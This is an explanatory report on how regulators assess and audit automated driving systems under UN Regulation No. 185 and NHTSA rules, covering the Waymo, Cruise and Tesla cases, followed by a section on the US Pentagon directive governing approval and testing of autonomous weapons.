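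An assessor can check this in an afternoon, but the result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the model driver took half a second longer to react, the limit would rise to 26 metres, and a collision with the car that cut in at 25 metres would be excusable. The model also covers only braking. A careful driver might have seen the other car drifting towards the line and slowed down before it crossed.

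The behaviour-based approach can cover that kind of foresight. The manufacturer describes what good drivers do, such as slowing down beside a parked school bus, and tests whether the system does the same. This approach is harder to quantify, and somebody has to decide which behaviours to include.

A third possibility is to compare total harm. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. BMW aimed for a "positive risk balance", broadly meaning that the system should reduce overall risk. A system could achieve this by never speeding or falling asleep, yet still be worse than a careful driver at noticing children. It would then reduce total casualties without meeting the UN standard in every situation.

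The Alliance prefers to rely on "absence of unreasonable risk" until research provides a better benchmark. That standard may be easier to defend in an American court, but it doesn't seem any easier to measure.

### What the assessor does

The UN's working party on automated vehicles has drafted a guidance document that lists each requirement with an explanation and examples but creates no new obligations. The latest version dates from 13 November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

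Assessors start by auditing the safety management system and reading the safety case. They also consider whether the manufacturer's tests cover the ODD. A Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests looking at the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and at how these depend on one another. According to the proposal, none of them is enough alone. Another proposal says that test participants should resemble the expected users, so a manufacturer should not test only with its own engineers.

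No assessor can trace every claim to the raw data, so assessors have to sample. If a safety case makes 400 claims and 20 of them have inadequate evidence, an assessor who checks 30 at random has about a 20% chance of missing all 20. If only one claim has inadequate evidence, the chance of missing it is more than 92%. It is therefore better to start with the claims whose failure would kill someone, and to add a few random ones so that the manufacturer cannot predict the whole list.

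The assessor can then run confirmatory tests, using the system description and the safety claims to choose them. The tests may take place on a track, on a road or in simulation, and under conditions inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the ODD show whether the car detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for. SAE International proposed letting the assessor ask the manufacturer for additional scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

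A summer 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs sets out what happens when a car fails a confirmatory test. The assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, who repeats the test. If the car fails again, the manufacturer develops a remedy and supplies evidence that it works. If the car passes, the assessor and manufacturer discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do. The proposal's summary doesn't say who decides if they can't agree, but under type approval the authority can withhold its approval, which should give it more leverage.

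A disagreement between simulation and track matters even when the car passes both tests, because it can cast doubt on other simulated passes. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stop 1.5 metres short of a dummy pedestrian, but on the track it stops 0.6 metres short. The simulator overestimated the margin by 0.9 metres. If the manufacturer has simulated 100,000 such encounters, and the car stopped with less than 0.9 metres to spare in 4,000 of them, those 4,000 passes are no longer reliable evidence that the real car would have stopped in time.

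The manufacturer might find that the simulated tyres grip too well, correct this and run all the encounters again. It should then compare the simulator with new track tests, because a model adjusted to match one test will match that test. It could instead keep the old simulator and require a larger margin, but only after enough comparisons to know how large the error can be. Braking distance is fairly easy to check this way, but it is much harder to show that a camera network responds to a simulated pedestrian as it would to a real one.

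The forum's members have not decided how to grade such errors. They are considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules, using the approach in No. 185. The open questions include credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications authorities should have, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

SAE's proposal would require a root cause analysis whenever the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show how it dealt with the cause before the system could be approved. With an end-to-end network, the manufacturer may only be able to show that the error went away after engineers added similar scenes to the training data, which is evidence of a fix but doesn't identify the cause.

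### Why not a fixed driving test?

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A fixed test would have advantages, because every manufacturer would face the same one, the result would be clear, and the test could fit within American law.

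A single test is hard to design because driverless vehicles do very different things. A lorry that drives itself only on motorways and a taxi that works only in a city centre have few dangerous situations in common, so a test that suited both would leave out most of what matters for either. The European Union gave a related reason in an earlier rule for fully automated vehicles: the systems are so complex that the manufacturer's own documentation needs to supplement the tests.

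Learned components are another reason not to rely on a fixed list of tests. If the rules listed 50 track tests, developers could train a network on those 50 situations until it passed, and it might drive no better anywhere else. With a safety case, the manufacturer must argue that the vehicle is safe across the whole ODD, and the assessor can pick tests that the developers did not expect.

The main objection is that two assessors may reach different decisions about equally good evidence. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance notes that the draft gave no guidance on how many scenarios are enough. It also doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules require. The Alliance's members have an interest in lighter oversight, and the group still supported adopting the global regulation, but the objection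 is strong. Mutual recognition makes it stronger, because a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell the car in many other countries.

Supporters can reply that the guidance will make assessors' judgments more consistent, and that authorities will learn from one another. The UN working party has set up workshops where authorities can compare interpretations, and a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. In-service reports should also reveal whether an authority keeps approving bad systems.

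This reply is reasonable but incomplete. The guidance is not binding, and one Commission proposal removed its references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes in tests of how the car hands over control or stops when it can no longer continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain found some requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Relying on in-service reports to correct an authority also exposes the public to risk in the meantime. A safer check would be to give the same safety case to several authorities and see whether they agree.

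### Waymo's safety case and its auditors

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published more safety evidence than most of its competitors. It operates mainly in the United States, so it did not need federal approval of a safety case. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, as in the UN rules. Below it, Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, such as a failed sensor; those from its driving decisions; and those from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Outsiders can judge this method, but they cannot check the conclusion because the paper does not include all the evidence.

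UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, gives an assessor one way to examine such a case. It lists many topics that a safety case should address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of pedestrians, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. Some topics are mandatory, while the developer may leave out others with a good reason. The assessor checks that the case covers them and that its arguments are coherent and supported by the evidence. The assessor must be independent of the developers but may work for the same company.

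The standard also asks for safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims. If a company claims that its car fails to notice a cyclist less than once in 10,000 encounters, it has to keep counting these failures in service and reopen the claim if the rate is worse. Long lists of this kind are good for catching things the developers forgot, but they do less to make assessments consistent, since two assessors can agree that a topic is covered and disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

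In November 2025 Waymo announced that outside auditors had examined its safety case programme and its remote assistance, in which staff advise cars in situations the software cannot handle confidently. An audit of a safety case programme can show that a company writes, reviews and updates its safety case as it claims to, but not whether its cars are safe. Waymo has an unusual amount of data on the safety of its cars.

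### What Waymo's crash rates show

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes, matched for location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but that figure is much less certain because it is based on far fewer events. Waymo's cars did not have significantly more crashes than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

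Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead. The other party usually files the claim, so this measure depends less on what Waymo chooses to report, and it also gives some indication of who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles there were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26. Two injury claims is a small number, but seeing two or fewer would be very unlikely if the true rate produced more than about seven on average. Even with seven, the reduction in injury claims would be more than 70%.

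These differences are large, and two rather different methods agree on them. Only an implausible amount of error could explain them away, but several gaps remain.

Waymo supplies the mileage and, for the larger study, the crash reports. An outside auditor could check both, which would be worthwhile because other companies have filed incomplete reports. The human figures leave out minor crashes that people do not report to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

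The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Most of these miles were on city streets in warm parts of the United States, so they provide little evidence about driving in snow. The results combine data from many versions of the software, so if a new version were worse, the good record of earlier versions would hide this for some time.

Safety claims about deaths are harder to verify. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver and had been involved in two fatal crashes that year, one in January and one in September. In both crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. Under the calculation in the opening section, which ignores fault, a fleet with two fatal crashes needs to drive about 500 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the national one.

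The comparison also falls short of the UN standard because its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. A system could beat that benchmark easily and still be worse than a competent and careful driver. Waymo has addressed this separately with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) placed this model and Waymo's system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, in the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. This comparison is closer to what the UN rules require, but the sample was small, Waymo designed the model, and the result depends on the simulator.

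Crash rates can also miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported many similar violations, and Waymo recalled its software that December. No child had been injured, so the fault had barely affected the crash statistics, but a behaviour-based test with one parked bus might have found it.

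## Cruise and Tesla: disputes over crash records

Most of what American regulators know about a crash involving automated driving comes from the company that made the vehicle. Regulators get a full account only if the company keeps the data, can find it and hands it over. Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had video of its worst crash but at first told regulators only part of what happened. Tesla said for more than a year that it did not have the most important data from a fatal crash, until the victims' side recovered the data from the wrecked car.

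### The San Francisco collision

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, which also hit her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

This second movement was the driving failure. Cruise said in a blog post that the first impact was unavoidable and that the car then mistook it for a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a minor collision, which is sensible after scraping a van but dangerous when a person is under the car. The car could have continued for 100 feet or more, but it stopped when it detected interference with a tyre.

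The reporting failure began the next morning. Cruise (2024) filed a report on it with California's utilities commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report after reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The collision. Within minutes Cruise has a 14-second video, which leaves out the dragging |
| 3 October, 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras is ready, but Cruise's system alerts nobody |
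| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car seems to have moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA, the federal regulator |
| 24 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permit |

More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met any officials. NHTSA had asked in advance how the car moved after the impact and whether it could tell someone was trapped. Notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting show one of its lawyers considered the movement the "biggest issue candidly", but the team decided to play the full video and wait for questions. The presenter's home internet connection was poor, the video kept freezing or going blank, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the video file within hours.

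Meetings with other officials were similar, although the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and discussed the dragging. Reporters fared worst, because Cruise kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior communications staff knew this was wrong.

The DMV said Cruise had shown it video of only part of the accident, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, but a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them.

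That last finding deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Quinn Emanuel also could not reach some witnesses. Notes from an earlier internal review describe a remote operator who could "see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel learned of the remote operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff.

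By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise, as IoT World Today reported. The penalties followed that year:

- In June, California's utilities commission approved a settlement of $112,500.
- In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. Its first written reports had left out the dragging.
- In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case.

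The November admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more favorable interpretation. The three payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise's driverless taxi service never resumed, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

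After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs camera images and other data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use this file to make a video showing what the software detected and where it planned to steer. The victims' side began asking for the data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation for not producing it. Tesla said it had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, and found neither. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

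In fact, the snapshot had reached Tesla within moments of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system confirmed receipt and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on was risky because software updates could have overwritten the snapshot.

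The police still had the computers and gave them to the plaintiffs in August 2024. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who worked from a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

The two sides disagreed about why Tesla had not found the data. The plaintiffs accused the company of trying to delete it and of steering the police away from it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said it had no reason to hide evidence that helped its defence. A Tesla manager testified that the server copy had probably been deleted or moved by accident, according to a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, Singleton Schreiber. Bloom did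 not find enough evidence of intent, but she made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' cost of retrieving the data.

The snapshot mattered to the question of blame. It showed the software detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through them. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 91 feet a second, so the first detection came about 1.9 seconds before impact. Braking as hard as the UN's reference driver, the car would have needed about 165 feet to stop. Braking that hard from three-tenths of a second after the detection would have cut the impact speed to about 23 miles an hour. The plaintiffs also said other recovered data would show the radar detecting the Chevrolet from more than 350 feet, which would have left nearly four seconds. Tesla used the same video to argue that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. It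 also said he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death in a case tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

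Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the missing data. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. Its case page lists the appeal as pending.

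### Four conditions for auditability

For an outsider to audit a crash, four things have to be true. The two cases went wrong in different places.

| Condition | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the event | Yes | Yes |
| The record survives intact | Yes | Only just: the car had marked its copy for deletion, and Tesla could not find its own |
| An outsider may obtain the record | Partly: NHTSA had the full video within hours, but reporters were shown a shorter one | Yes, but only through a lawsuit, more than five years after the crash |
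| The outsider can read it without the maker's help | Anyone can watch the video, but it does not explain why the car moved | Only with the help of a skilled hacker |

Both vehicles met the first condition easily. Cruise's records of its own conduct were worse. Its incident database could show who had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene, and no reliable record showed which video the DMV had watched. If Cruise had sent the DMV the video file before the meeting, there would have been much less to dispute.

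Tesla's routine of deleting the car's copy of the crash data leaves the company with the only dependable copy, even though it may be the defendant. Deletion saves storage, but the car could keep its copy until an investigator also has one. The automatic confirmation proved unexpectedly useful because it showed that Tesla had received the data, even though the company could not find it.

A right to obtain a record is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the record contains. San Francisco police let Cruise take its car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video, which didn't show the dragging. The Florida police kept the right hardware for five years but relied on a Tesla employee to tell them what was on it.

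The fourth condition has long been a problem at Tesla. Fortune (2018) reported that after a fatal crash in California, investigators needed the company's help because only Tesla could read the data. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Tighter access may improve security by making data harder to steal or alter, but investigators then need an authorised way to read it. The UN rules for driverless vehicles require a standard format, and EASA expects aviation applicants to supply reading tools. American rules require a commercially available tool for ordinary crash recorders, which store a few seconds of basic data such as speed and braking, but the requirement doesn't cover everything in a Tesla snapshot.

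### What American companies must report

Companies file their crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Reporting requirements are lighter for driver assistance, such as Autopilot, than for automated driving.

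| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |

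The 2025 version of the order abolished the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. Companies also no longer have to file a report in months when they have no crashes, or update reports at fixed intervals when nothing has changed. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend about 19,000 hours a year on the order, down from 31,000. The agency's chief counsel said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process".

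Removing the one-day deadline probably matters little for a case like Cruise's, since the company knew about the dragging within nine hours. Ending fixed updates could matter more, because Cruise disclosed the dragging to NHTSA in a 30-day report. The current order requires a company to update its first report only when it receives materially new information, and Cruise already had the information. Leaving it out of the first report would still be a violation, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day and a maximum of about $139 million.

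The order requires companies to submit a form and a written narrative rather than the recording itself, so it relies on them to report honestly, which Cruise failed to do. Some commenters wanted independent verification. NHTSA refused, saying that verification would delay reports and add work, and that it can investigate further when a report looks serious. This reasoning is fair if the report includes enough detail for NHTSA to recognize a serious crash.

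A company also has to report only crashes it has heard about. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the example of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford had a programme that collected data on the system's performance, but had not designed it to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash from social media two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to have a duty to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, noting that it already covers information from any source. Under that definition, a company that collects less crash data will still have fewer crashes to report.

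### Trade secrets, privacy and public disclosure

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and all or part of the narrative. A narrative can reveal how a company's sensors or software work, and federal law requires NHTSA to protect genuine trade secrets. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

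Consumer Reports has the stronger argument about the narrative, since a company can describe what its car did without explaining the software. Outsiders also need the software version to tell whether an update stopped a certain kind of crash, and the ODD answer to tell whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. The ODD answer is only a yes or no, which seems unlikely to help a competitor.

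Privacy is a better reason to withhold video. According to Quinn Emanuel's interviews, Cruise's chief executive wanted reporters to see only the Nissan hitting the woman, partly to avoid showing her injuries. But Cruise could have said, without identifying her, that the car had dragged her 20 feet. NHTSA removes personal information before it publishes reports, which seems a reasonable compromise as long as investigators can see the originals.

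Carmakers object to publication for a different reason. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) says that crash counts without mileage cannot support valid comparisons. It is right, because a company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a much better rate than one with 10 crashes in a million. Companies that monitor their vehicles closely also find more crashes to report. NHTSA admits, too, that companies have mislabelled driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. Publishing mileage would help with comparisons, but NHTSA declined to require it, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

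The Alliance also wants to drop driver assistance from the order, because companies have to review every crash they hear about and about half of new American cars now offer such a system. Crashes like the one in Key Largo would then no longer have to be reported. The Alliance also wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a UN rule for driver assistance. The order would then not cover a crash that happened six seconds after a system handed control to a surprised driver, and NHTSA keeps the longer window partly to catch such cases.

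The Alliance also wants a single national database and a ban on separate state and local reporting. One form would save work, and NHTSA also wants fewer conflicting state rules. But it was a state agency that took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. NHTSA says it cannot share confidential parts of the reports with state governments, so under the Alliance's plan a state might have to judge a company from a report with the narrative blacked out.

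## The US directive on autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012, a weapon that chooses its own targets may need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. By contrast, a company can put an automated car on American roads without prior federal approval. The directive's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also sets out how the armed services must test autonomous weapons and asks for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain.

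Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise the services, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on what the services could develop.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 may bring a bigger change. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update, so suppliers still have to work from the 2023 text.

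### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find and rank possible targets itself, and steer to the one the operator chooses.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval, and neither do autonomous weapons with certain defensive or non-lethal uses. The table shows how these exemptions apply to some hypothetical weapons.

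| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks the tank that an operator marked on a screen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun shoots down a wave of missiles while a sailor supervises | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against equipment |
| A similar gun protects an uncrewed boat | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against equipment |
| A jammer finds enemy drones and disrupts their radios | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
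| A gun at a base chooses and fires at attackers on foot | Yes | The targets are people |
| A drone searches a valley for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model of tank is a type of target, not a specific group |

The defensive exemptions make sense because people may be too slow to approve each shot. If 20 missiles reach a ship within a minute, the crew has an average of three seconds for each. A sailor can still stop the ship's gun if it starts firing at the wrong targets.

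Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The Pentagon's purchasing rules are also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. But the working group advises on exemptions only when a service asks, so the service that wants the weapon is the first to decide whether the weapon needs senior approval.

That decision depends on both what the weapon can do and how the service intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out an entire attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The same drone could therefore be exempt under one operating procedure and need approval under another. An auditor would want a record of which mode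 was on during each attack, since the hardware would look the same in either mode.

"Specific target group" is also hard to define. A Just Security article gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered and, at 20 km/h, could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres, among other vehicles. If the drones search for them one by one, the software has to identify which tanks belonged to the original group, and the directive does not specify whether the operator still counts as having selected those targets.

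### What the officials check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. The first review comes before "formal development", which starts after a preliminary design exists, so the review does not cover early research. The second review comes before operational use, even if the weapon is officially a prototype.

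| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators can exercise it |
| Limits on time and area | The design keeps attacks within them, or makes the weapon stop or ask | – |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | – |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
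| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | – | They have suitable training and an understandable interface |
| Law | Preliminary review complete | Review complete |

The directive's general policy calls for tests to show that a weapon keeps to its limits on time and area, but the list for the second review has no separate item for this. Officials who followed only that list could approve a weapon without checking the test results against the limits promised in the design.

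"Appropriate levels of human judgement" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. It does not require constant human control of the weapon. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy covering both ship defences and drones, but a supplier cannot test against the phrase until somebody turns it into a specific requirement, such as "the operator can cancel any attack up to two seconds before impact".

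The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Minimising them means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Some such qualification is needed because a weapon could avoid all unintended engagements by never firing. But the reviewers have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

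In cases of urgent military need, any official who takes part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. However, the directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a senior review later.

Outsiders can do little to check how well this works. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A law passed in December 2024 should give Congress more information, because it requires annual reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

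### Who has to be able to explain the weapon

The directive requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The degree required depends on how much harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could do. "Explainable by" means that personnel must be able to explain the technology themselves, whereas EASA asks whether a system gives pilots an explanation they can use.

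The directive does not define "relevant personnel". On the narrowest reading, the term could mean a few engineers on the project. A better way to interpret it is to start with the tasks the directive gives to different people and ask what each of them needs to know. The tests in the last column are suggestions, not Pentagon policy.

| Person | Task | How to test whether the weapon meets the demand |
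|---|---|---|
| Operator | Activates, supervises and deactivates the weapon | Ask the operator to predict what it will do in a range of situations |
| Commander | Authorises its use within the law of war | Ask for the permitted targets, area and duration, and for the conditions in which it tends to fail |
| Tester | Judges its performance and later changes | Ask the tester to reproduce a failure from the records and identify the network's training data |
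| Lawyer | Reviews its legality | Ask the lawyer to trace each claim about what it can distinguish to a test result |

If the weapon attacks in 45 of the 50 situations used to test an operator's predictions, an operator who always predicts an attack will score 90% without understanding the weapon. The test should therefore include about as many situations in which the weapon should not attack as ones in which it should. The situations should also be new to the operator.

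None of these tests requires anyone to understand a network's weights. Most weapons that use machine learning could probably pass them with good records, thorough testing and careful training. A stricter reading would require somebody to explain why the network chose a particular object, which would rule out most learned target recognition. The text supports either reading, so a supplier would do well to get the Pentagon's interpretation in writing before choosing a design.

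The directive leaves out investigators. It requires the services to collect data after the initial operational tests, as the Pentagon's testing office directs, but it does not require a record of every attack. A weapon could satisfy everyone listed in the table and still leave almost no evidence for an investigator trying to learn a year later why it hit a bus.

### How the tests work

Military testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, the programme office and its contractors look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. A test organisation in the same service, but outside the programme, usually runs these trials. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give an independent view. The Director approves the plans for major programmes and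 judges the results.

The directive adds several requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, try to hack the weapon, and check how well it performs against enemies who adapt to it.

Testers would learn very little from a single accuracy figure, because the share of attacks that are unintended also depends on which vehicles are in the area. Suppose a drone recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and 980 civilian vehicles, it would identify about 20 tanks and ten civilian vehicles as targets. About a third of its attacks would be unintended engagements, even though it classified 99% of the vehicles correctly. In an area with only tanks, the same drone would have no unintended engagements of this kind. The approval should therefore specify where commanders can use it.

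Enemies make the problem worse because they choose the conditions. Suppose the drone makes the wrong decision in 1% of ordinary scenes but in 60% of those with a heated decoy. If decoys appear in one test scene out of 100, the overall error rate is about 1.6%. If the enemy then puts decoys in half the scenes, the rate rises to about 30%, even though the drone has not changed. Aviation authorities can reasonably ask for test data that match future conditions, because haze does not adapt to exploit an aircraft's weaknesses. For a weapon, testers should report the error rate in the worst conditions they can find alongside the average rate, and give a team playing the enemy time to look for those conditions.

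The directive organises some of the retesting around "operating states", such as safe, searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A state transition matrix is a table that describes how the weapon can move between these states. With five states there are 20 possible moves, and testers can check that the weapon never goes straight from "safe" to "attacking". A sixth state, such as "waiting for confirmation", adds ten more. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

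This method suits hand-written control logic but works poorly for learned components. An engineer can retrain the network that recognises tanks without adding a state or changing a transition. The drone still moves from "searching" to "tracking", but it may now mistake buses for tanks and track them. The directive requires appropriate tests after any change, but the matrix does not show how much testing to repeat.

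### Keeping track of what is in the weapon

The directive also requires weapons with AI to be quick to reprogram, so that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour. This requirement is in tension with the demand for thorough testing. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, engineers might retrain the network in two days, while a new operational test could take weeks. To address this, the directive calls for automated tests and simulation whenever feasible. These can quickly show whether the retrained network still passes the old tests, but they provide weaker evidence about how it handles the decoy, because engineers may have only a few pictures of it.

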